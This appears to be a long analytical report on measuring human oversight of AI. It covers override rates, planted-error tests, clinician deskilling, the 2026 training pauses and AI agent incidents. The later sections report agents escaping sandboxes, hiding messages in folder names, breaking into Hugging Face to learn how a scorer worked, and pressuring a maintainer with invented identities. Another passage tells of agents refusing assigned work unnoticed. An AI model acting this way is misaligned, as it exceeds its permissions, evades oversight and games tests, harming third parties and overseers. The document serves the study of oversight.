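The company's figures on human attention bear more directly on control. An internal study that Anthropic published in October found that agents' working hours passed employees' in March 2026. By August, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. An employee who spent all their time checking would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to iXBT's report on Anthropic's hiring (2026).

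Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That is mildly reassuring, because someone still has to direct a waiting agent, but it also gives the company a reason to stop making agents wait. If the waiting time fell sharply while reviewers got no extra time to check, an observer should suspect that people had stopped checking rather than become faster at it.

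### Two ways to reach the same override rate

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations or actions that a human rejects, changes or stops. It seems to measure control more directly, but it can fall for opposite reasons.

Suppose an AI system at a benefits agency recommends whether to approve each claim, and an official reviews every recommendation. At first the system is wrong 10% of the time. The official catches 80% of its errors and never rejects a correct recommendation, so she overrides 8% of recommendations and misses errors in another 2%. Two years later she overrides only 1.6%.

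| | AI is wrong | Official catches | Override rate | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Two years later, if the AI has improved | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Two years later, if the official has stopped looking closely | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Wrong decisions fall by four-fifths in the second row and more than quadruple in the third. The override rate is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so the override rate alone is not enough to calculate both.

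Both changes could happen together, since a reviewer who rarely sees an error has less reason to look for one. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the official catches 16% of its errors, she misses errors in about 1.7% of cases. That is slightly better than the 2% she missed at the start, so an agency that measured only the quality of its decisions would see no problem. But if a faulty update then pushed the AI's error rate back up to 10%, she would miss errors in 8.4% of cases, because she had come to check less carefully while the AI was reliable.

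Real reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If this inattentive official rejects 1% of the correct ones, her override rate rises from about 0.3% to 1.3%. Three-quarters of her overrides are then mistakes, even though the higher rate looks like an improvement.

### What people approve, and what they are never asked

The best records of people overruling AI come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, asked for permission before most actions until August 2026, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most commands are routine and probably deserve approval, but users' preferences matter in choosing a plan. Someone who looked only at permission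 requests would wrongly conclude that users had nearly stopped steering the agent.

The 97% also covers only the actions that people were asked about. A quarter of sessions began with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Such settings can change the override rate even if nobody's judgement changes. For instance, if users exempt routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier on average, and users would probably reject more of them.

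Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier approval figure of 93%. If the two figures were comparable, rejections would have fallen from 7% to 3%. But they may cover different users and settings, and the models had improved in the meantime. Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has used an automated check by default for new sessions on several plans, so many users are no longer asked for approval. Anyone who followed the old series past that date would see human rejections disappear because of this product decision.

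Experienced users seem to supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does from the user's instruction until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step, watch the work as a whole and step in when something goes wrong.

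This is plausible, and it would be a pattern of safe adoption that an observer who counted only approvals would mistake for a loss of control. But if experienced users set longer tasks, each turn contains more that they might want to interrupt, so the rate of interruptions per action could have fallen. Many interruptions also don't correct anything. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had already received enough help.

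At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This looks like the second row of the benefits table, in which people intervene less because the AI has improved. That interpretation depends on how well the success measure caught errors. The study relied on Claude for its classifications, so a task could have counted as a success if the user and Claude both missed an error.

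Anthropic's data from other companies' agents is less reassuring. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One innocent reason is that approving every step of a long task is impractical. Still, an average across all tasks would overstate how closely people supervise the complex ones.

### What reviewers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about both reviewing the code an agent writes and approving the actions it takes along the way, which earlier research had usually studied separately. An action can do damage that never appears in the code. For example, an agent might delete data or read a password and still produce a good program.

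Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So a company could truthfully report that people reviewed all its AI-written code even if many of them often approved the agents' actions without looking closely. Developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. Perhaps heavier users both hear about more incidents and approve more out of habit, but the survey can't settle this because it measured everything at one time.

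The sample was not representative, and the developers described their own behaviour, so their accounts may not be accurate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their behaviour also differed from what they had said they intended to do. Developers who sincerely believe they check everything would give reassuring survey answers even if they had stopped noticing errors.

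### Testing people with planted errors

A more direct test is to give reviewers examples they should reject and count how many they let through. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this test to reveal "rubber-stamping", in which people approve whatever the AI proposes.

In the benefits agency, a manager could add fictional claims with known errors to the official's queue. She has a 20% chance of missing each error if she still checks properly, and an 84% chance if she has stopped looking closely. One miss is therefore 4.2 times as likely if she has stopped looking closely, and three misses in a row are about 74 times as likely, provided each miss is independent of the others. The override rate of 1.6%, by comparison, was equally likely in both cases.

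Planted errors also let the agency estimate how often the AI is wrong. Under the same assumption of no mistaken overrides,

AI's error rate = override rate ÷ catch rate

so 1.6% divided by 80% gives an error rate of 2%, and 1.6% divided by 16% gives 10%.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind before it changed Claude Code's default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

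The decline is the most useful part of the result, because it measures what happens to people who have approved a long run of requests. The level is harder to apply elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted file, and programmers at work may be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated might also be more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of constant approval requests, but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the automated check protects users from malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

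The formula for the AI's error rate fails badly here. Dividing the 3% of requests that users reject by the 13.6% catch rate would imply that 22% of Claude Code's requests were dangerous, which is not believable. Users must reject most requests for other reasons, such as changing their minds or preferring a different approach. Estimating errors from an override rate therefore requires first separating the overrides that correct errors from those that express a preference.

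### When an automated check does better

The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check would have allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Human review could have helped most with the commands that the check missed, but the testers refused only about 5% of those, compared with 13.6% of all the commands.

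Records of real use give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and both groups excluded harmful sessions that the safety system had not flagged.

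These results make a low human catch rate a much weaker warning sign of the delegation pathway, because automated monitoring can also do much of the checking when AI is adopted safely. Claude Code's users can return to manual approval at any time, and administrators can switch off the automated check. But if the experiment is a fair guide, manual approval catches about one dangerous command in seven. A user who distrusted the automated check would therefore have little alternative to doing the risky work personally.

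The automated checks also need testing. In August 2026, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time. A monitor examined every action before it took effect and, Mint reports, blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people. The counts would be the same whether those 50 were the only cases that needed human judgement or 50 of several thousand. A company could find out by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour among the rest and recording how many reached a person. If the monitor had the same blind spot as the agents, this test would reveal it only if the planted transcripts included that kind of misbehaviour.

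### What planted errors miss

Testers can plant only errors that they know how to recognise. An official might catch every claim with a wrong date of birth but miss a pattern of refusals that disadvantaged people with irregular incomes, because nobody at the agency had thought to look for it. This limitation is more serious if an AI is seizing power. A faulty system makes the same errors whoever is checking, but a system with hidden aims could learn which errors a reviewer tends to miss and make only those, so a reviewer who caught 80% of planted errors might catch none of the system's deliberate ones.

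A commenter on the post argues that oversight can also fail when the reviewer notices the error. Staff may be unwilling to act because of legal liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly. Scoring only whether someone flagged the error would give such an organisation full marks. A better version of the test would leave the planted error in place until someone with authority stopped it, and measure how long that took.

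A summary on the investment platform Webull of an Anthropic safety report describes something like an accidental version of this test. Claude agents refused to do parts of an assigned task, and the operators did not notice until a manual review three days later. Refusing work is less dangerous than doing unauthorised work, but the operators had set this task and had good reason to want it done. The case is therefore some evidence that people can lose track of agents for days without being deceived.

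Planted errors in the AI's recommendations also do not test whether people would notice what the AI left out. Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of omission agenda control. A manager could test for it by removing the best bid from a shortlist and seeing whether the committee asks for more options.

In RAND's interview, Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An agency could test for the same tendency by having officials decide a random sample of claims before they see the AI's recommendation, then letting them revise their decisions after seeing it. If they often replaced correct decisions with wrong ones, the AI would be settling cases that the officials could have settled better alone. If they changed only their mistakes, the AI would be helping them, even if they agreed with it just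 as often. This comparison would suit the "agency audits" that Boudreaux says RAND is developing to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

### Decisions outside software

Most of these figures concern programmers, and many come from users of one company's product. Software is probably one of the easier places to keep control of AI. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works and can often restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible. By contrast, a benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim may learn of the error only if the claimant appeals, and the people most harmed may be the least able to appeal. A low rate of successful appeals could mean that the agency's decisions are good or that claimants have given up.

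A falling override rate would be even harder to interpret in courts, lending and the armed forces than in software, because fewer errors come to light by themselves. A wrongly refused borrower never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. After a strike, an army may have no independent record of who was at the target. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns more generally that the data systems needed to track AI's effects are struggling to keep up with the technology.

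An institution could still collect useful evidence at fairly low cost by recording what the AI recommended, what the human decided, how long the human took and whether anyone later found an error. Lenders and agencies could add fictional cases with known answers, and armed forces could do the same in exercises. Even without these cases, the time taken can show that a human did not properly review a decision, because nobody can examine a long file in a few seconds, even if their decisions rarely turn out to be wrong.

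### Which observations favour delegation over safe adoption

The post on measuring disempowerment also proposes asking how well people can predict what a system will do. Its example is an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. Some formal definitions of power count the outcomes a person could bring about from their current position. The owner of the remote might be enormously powerful by such a definition, but in practice she can't steer anything. The same would be true of a minister who could change any setting in a welfare system but couldn't predict who would lose benefits as a result. An observer could test this by asking staff to forecast how the system would treat a set of ordinary cases after a rule change, then running the cases.

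The following probabilities are rough judgements to show how the measures compare. Nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Probability under delegation | Probability under safe adoption | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of the work rises | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The override rate falls | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Human reviewers miss most planted errors | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Staff cannot predict how the system will treat ordinary cases | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
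| People and automated checks together miss most planted errors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Staff notice a planted error but nobody stops it in time | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

The most disputable figure is the 0.6 for human reviewers under safe adoption. Someone who thinks automated checks will always need capable people behind them would lower it, which would raise the ratio. It is set fairly high because the 1,053 testers missed most of the planted errors, while an automated check caught most of them. The last three observations tend to occur together, so an observer who found all three should not multiply their ratios.

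Applied to Claude Code, these judgements slightly favour safe adoption. AI's share of the work has risen and users reject few requests, which barely changes the odds. But people and automated checks together caught about 90% of the planted commands, so the fifth observation did not occur. Its absence has probability 0.4 under delegation and 0.9 under safe adoption, so an observer who started at 50:50 would lower the probability of delegation to about 31%. However, the commands were all obviously dangerous, and the company that sells the product published the result. An independent test with subtler errors could easily move the estimate back.

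## Whether people can take back decisions they have handed over

A programmer who stops trusting Claude Code can switch it off and write the program herself, if she still knows how. A court, a hospital or a grid company may find it much harder to go back to working without AI. Two institutions could rely on AI equally heavily, but if only one of them could stop, only that one has adopted it safely.

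### Dependence and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, and they have no realistic way to regain it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets these conditions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a future economy run by AI to today's power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people who can't live without electricity still decide who gets it and what it costs, and they can replace power stations one at a time. The harm that would come from shutting a system off is therefore a sign of dependence. It would be a sign of lost control if people also couldn't change what the system did while it was running.

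The definition is about humanity as a whole, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. In the first history of the grid company, nobody there could run the grid or change the system's priorities. If a neighbouring company still employed engineers who balanced their grid by hand, the regulator could bring them in, and people might regain control within months. If every company had let its engineers go, the regulator would have nobody to bring in. Losses of control that look reversible individually could therefore be irreversible together, because each company's recovery depends on the others' staff.

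Nobody can directly observe that handing over a decision is permanent. If people have not taken it back by a certain date, that shows only that they have not done so yet, and anyone who claims that they never will has to explain why every realistic route is closed. A successful recovery is more conclusive, because a company that takes a function back has shown that it was able to.

### Three obstacles to reversal

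In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might never recover from the end state in his and Moon's model. AI systems would be in control, so they would have to decide to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And AI would be part of so many decision-making structures that removing it would be costly and complex.

The seriousness of the first obstacle depends on the pathway. A system with hidden aims would have a reason to refuse to hand over control, but one without them might do so when told to, and could even run the grid while it taught a new generation of engineers.

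Lost skills matter more when people have to take over quickly. Suppose it takes three years to train a grid engineer. If the AI system keeps working properly in the meantime, the company can train replacements before taking over, and its main loss is three years of wages. If the system breaks down or turns hostile, the company has to take over with the engineers it already has, and having too few would be a disaster.

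Removing an AI system can be difficult even when people agree to do it. Other copies may still be running, and other software may already have acted on its outputs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a shutdown plan should therefore identify what to stop, who can authorise it, and which services must continue without the system. Any backup must also not share the system's faults. If a grid company's reserve scheduler runs on the same AI model as its main one, both may fail together.

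### The cost of withdrawing first

Competition could discourage people from taking back control even if all three obstacles were small. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition discourages holding back on AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same point to withdrawing it. A country that removed AI from its military, for example, would be outmatched by one that kept it.

Suppose two rival companies both worry about losing control of their AI systems. The table gives invented figures for one company's expected gain, minus the harm it expects from losing control.

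| | Rival keeps its AI | Rival withdraws its AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company keeps its AI** | 6 | 9 |
| **Company withdraws its AI** | 2 | 8 |

The company does better by keeping its AI, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both keep their systems and get 6, although each would get 8 if both withdrew their systems. A regulator could make both better off by ordering them to withdraw.

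Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure the penalty for withdrawing, and their argument applies most strongly to giving up AI altogether. A company can also keep using AI and pay to preserve its ability to stop, for example by keeping some engineers in practice. Competition discourages this spending too, since a rival without spare engineers can charge slightly less. But a regulator could impose a small cost on every company more easily than a ban, and the requirement would be easier to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would honour an agreement to halt AI development, because each would suspect the others of continuing in secret. By contrast, an inspector can test whether a company can run its grid by hand by asking it to do so.

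### Do skills fade?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

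Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

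The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study.

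The study's other results are a further reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the AI might have been expected to make up for it. A change in the patients, by contrast, would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

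Budzyń and colleagues draw a more worrying lesson from the same numbers. The doctors had done better before AI arrived than they later did with or without it. Someone who looked only at the later period would see 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and conclude that AI was helping. If people's skills do fade, an institution that compares its AI with its current staff could find the AI more and more valuable because the staff were getting worse.

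A Norwegian trial is more relevant to reversal because the researchers took the AI away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
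| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other examinations. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI held steady.

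The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a rate of about 23% to 31% after the AI was removed. These doctors also showed no measurable gain while they had the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial had no comparison group, so improvement with practice could have hidden some loss, especially among the less experienced doctors.

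All the doctors in both studies had practised without AI first. Someone who has never done a job unaided has no old skill to recover, and this would be true of the grid company's future engineers. The little evidence on trainees is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, although it covered only six doctors. But in colonoscopy the AI only points out possible growths, while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove. People who hand over a whole job get much less practice, so these studies probably understate how much skill they would lose.

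### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, which gives a limited test of whether they can still stop. OpenAI paused some training and shifted resources towards safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

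OpenAI's next pause, in September, was broader. After a research model got limited access to the internet, the company halted training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running trained models with tools) for its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI would not resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

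The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, when reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed. An 11-day pause would have started on 20 September, but Teknisk Ukeblad says OpenAI decided to pause on a Friday, which was the 25th. OpenAI may have counted from the day it stopped the run that caused the incident, in which case the broader pause lasted about six days.

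OpenAI used the time to have AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws the company had not known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. The work had therefore changed when it resumed, which is better evidence of control than a pause alone. But OpenAI relied on AI to find the flaws. If its staff could not have found them without it, the company still depended on AI to make AI safe.

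The pauses are some evidence against a strong version of the competition argument, because OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same. They are weak evidence about longer halts, because a company can stop training for a week or two without losing its place in the market, and the resources that OpenAI moved to safety work were not wasted. A better test would be a pause that continued while a competitor released a superior model.

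They are even weaker evidence about whether the rest of society could manage without AI. OpenAI stopped developing its most capable models and using them internally. For the grid company, the equivalent would be its supplier delaying the next version of the scheduling system. The installed version would keep running, and the engineers would be no better prepared to replace it.

Outsiders also learned of the resumption late, when OpenAI announced it on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outside observers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word for how long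 the pause lasted and much of what it achieved.

### Running a function without AI

A direct test is to take the AI away for a fixed time and measure how well people cope. The Norwegian trial did this for one medical task. Moon and Boudreaux recommend something similar for whole organisations, which would assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they began to lose it quickly.

For the grid company, a timed exercise could answer five questions.

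| Question | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| How quickly can people take over? | Time from the shutdown until engineers have a workable schedule |
| How much can they handle? | Share of normal demand that they meet |
| How well do they do it? | Power cuts, costs and errors compared with a normal week |
| How long can they keep going? | Time until exhaustion or a backlog forces them to turn the AI back on |
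| Can they change the rules? | Time to carry out a new instruction, such as putting hospitals first |

The last question matters because a company could keep operating by repeating last week's schedule, even if nobody there understood it well enough to change it.

The conditions of an exercise matter too. A company that knew the date could bring back retired engineers for the weekend, and an exercise is much easier on a mild spring weekend than on a cold winter evening. Surprise exercises would be more informative, but they could hurt people if they failed. The company could begin with a simulator, then try one district before the whole network.

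Passing a few exercises would not prove much. A company with a 22% chance of failing each exercise would still have about a 5% chance of passing 12 in a row, which is three years of quarterly exercises, if the results were independent. Measurements taken during the exercises, such as how long the work took, are more useful than the number of passes. If engineers took two hours to produce a schedule in the first year and nine hours in the third, the company would be losing its ability to take over even though it had passed every time.

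Failure would not prove the loss was permanent. The company could hire and train engineers and try again, and doing better the next time would be evidence of safe adoption. Repeated failure would be much more worrying if the company knew the cause and still could not afford to fix it because its competitors had no spare engineers either.

The exercises would reveal less about hidden aims. An AI waiting to seize power would have little reason to resist being switched off on Saturday if it expected to be running the grid again on Monday. A successful exercise is therefore better evidence that people haven't given away control of the grid than that the AI isn't planning to seize it, although engineers who could run the grid by hand would be just as useful after a seizure.

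## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

Switching an AI system off for a weekend tests the people who depend on it, but reveals little about what the system would do if it found a way past its limits. AI agents found ways past their limits several times in 2026, and in the largest case they broke into another company's computers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Two models took part in the intrusion. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained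 to be highly persistent did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did the rest.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the behaviour began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training could not reach online files it needed for its task. The agent tried to get out through a server that supplied software packages. It failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note on the same server asking for a different file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet.

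Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these probably have no solution. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to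 check for cheating and reject any flag obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

During the intrusion, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

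Early accounts of the agents' motives were partly wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR found that agents had recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and had joined anyway. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did from its own records, but the investigators needed OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning to find out why.

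### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the package server to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

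On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and took it offline. Staff removed the shared password the agents had used and blocked the routes they had exploited. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and found a new way to leave messages, by writing them in folder names.

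The repairs closed particular routes without changing what made agents look for such routes. OpenAI later found that the research model's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. During one of the model's training runs, agents probed off-limits parts of the system more and more often.

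OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, so it did not stop it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

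OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when staff investigating another alert found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored online. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords in its own response to the attack. OpenAI published the news the next day.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package as part of an attack. The package was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers whose owners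 had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, Claude had noted that this would be a real attack, and "not okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

In this case, the model mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

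The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a case of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with internet access and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, which quotes the institute, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. (The Institute for Security and Technology gives a total of 17, which does not match AISI's own figure.)

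In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. The volunteer saw through the attempt and refused the code. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says that the agents' attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

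Agents misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs, but in only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. These rates are not comparable, because AISI gave every agent a hard challenge and an internet connection, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably offered no way out of the test environment. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent had both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. If only 100 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had combined a hard task with an open connection, for example, the six incidents would be a rate of 6%.

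### How long it took people to find out

Two more cases became public in September. Google confirmed one from May. In the other, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. In the table, "operator" means whoever was running the agents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator knew | When others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
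| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | July, during the review of old runs | 30 July |
| Google's case | May | – | September |
| OpenAI's agents set up a message board and reach the internet | May | A team saw some of it around 26 May | 5 August |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (US government) |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
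| Agents act against real people in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public a day after connecting agents to the attack. Most of the delay came earlier, when staff had seen parts of the behaviour but not understood how serious it was. They had linked agents to the improvised message board 23 days before linking them to the attack. In the Medicare case, recognising the problem and disclosing it both took longer, and 84 days passed before the government heard about it.

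These delays are probably shorter than is typical, because the table can't include cases that nobody has discovered yet, and the hardest cases to discover are likely to have the longest delays.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which can give outside observers some encouragement. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target, because it is an AI company and uses AI to defend itself. Similar agents could have broken into an ordinary business and done more damage before anyone noticed.

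### What the agents were trying to achieve

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the agents in all of these incidents were focused on completing the task, or appearing to complete it, and were not pursuing a broader goal. OpenAI calls the actions in its own case "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These accounts differ mostly in wording. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a particular flaw, but the agents treated the task as getting a passing score.

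The agents broke out mostly on tasks they had not solved, which supports this reading. If they had wanted power for some purpose of their own, they would have had about as much reason to break out when their tasks were solvable as when they were impossible.

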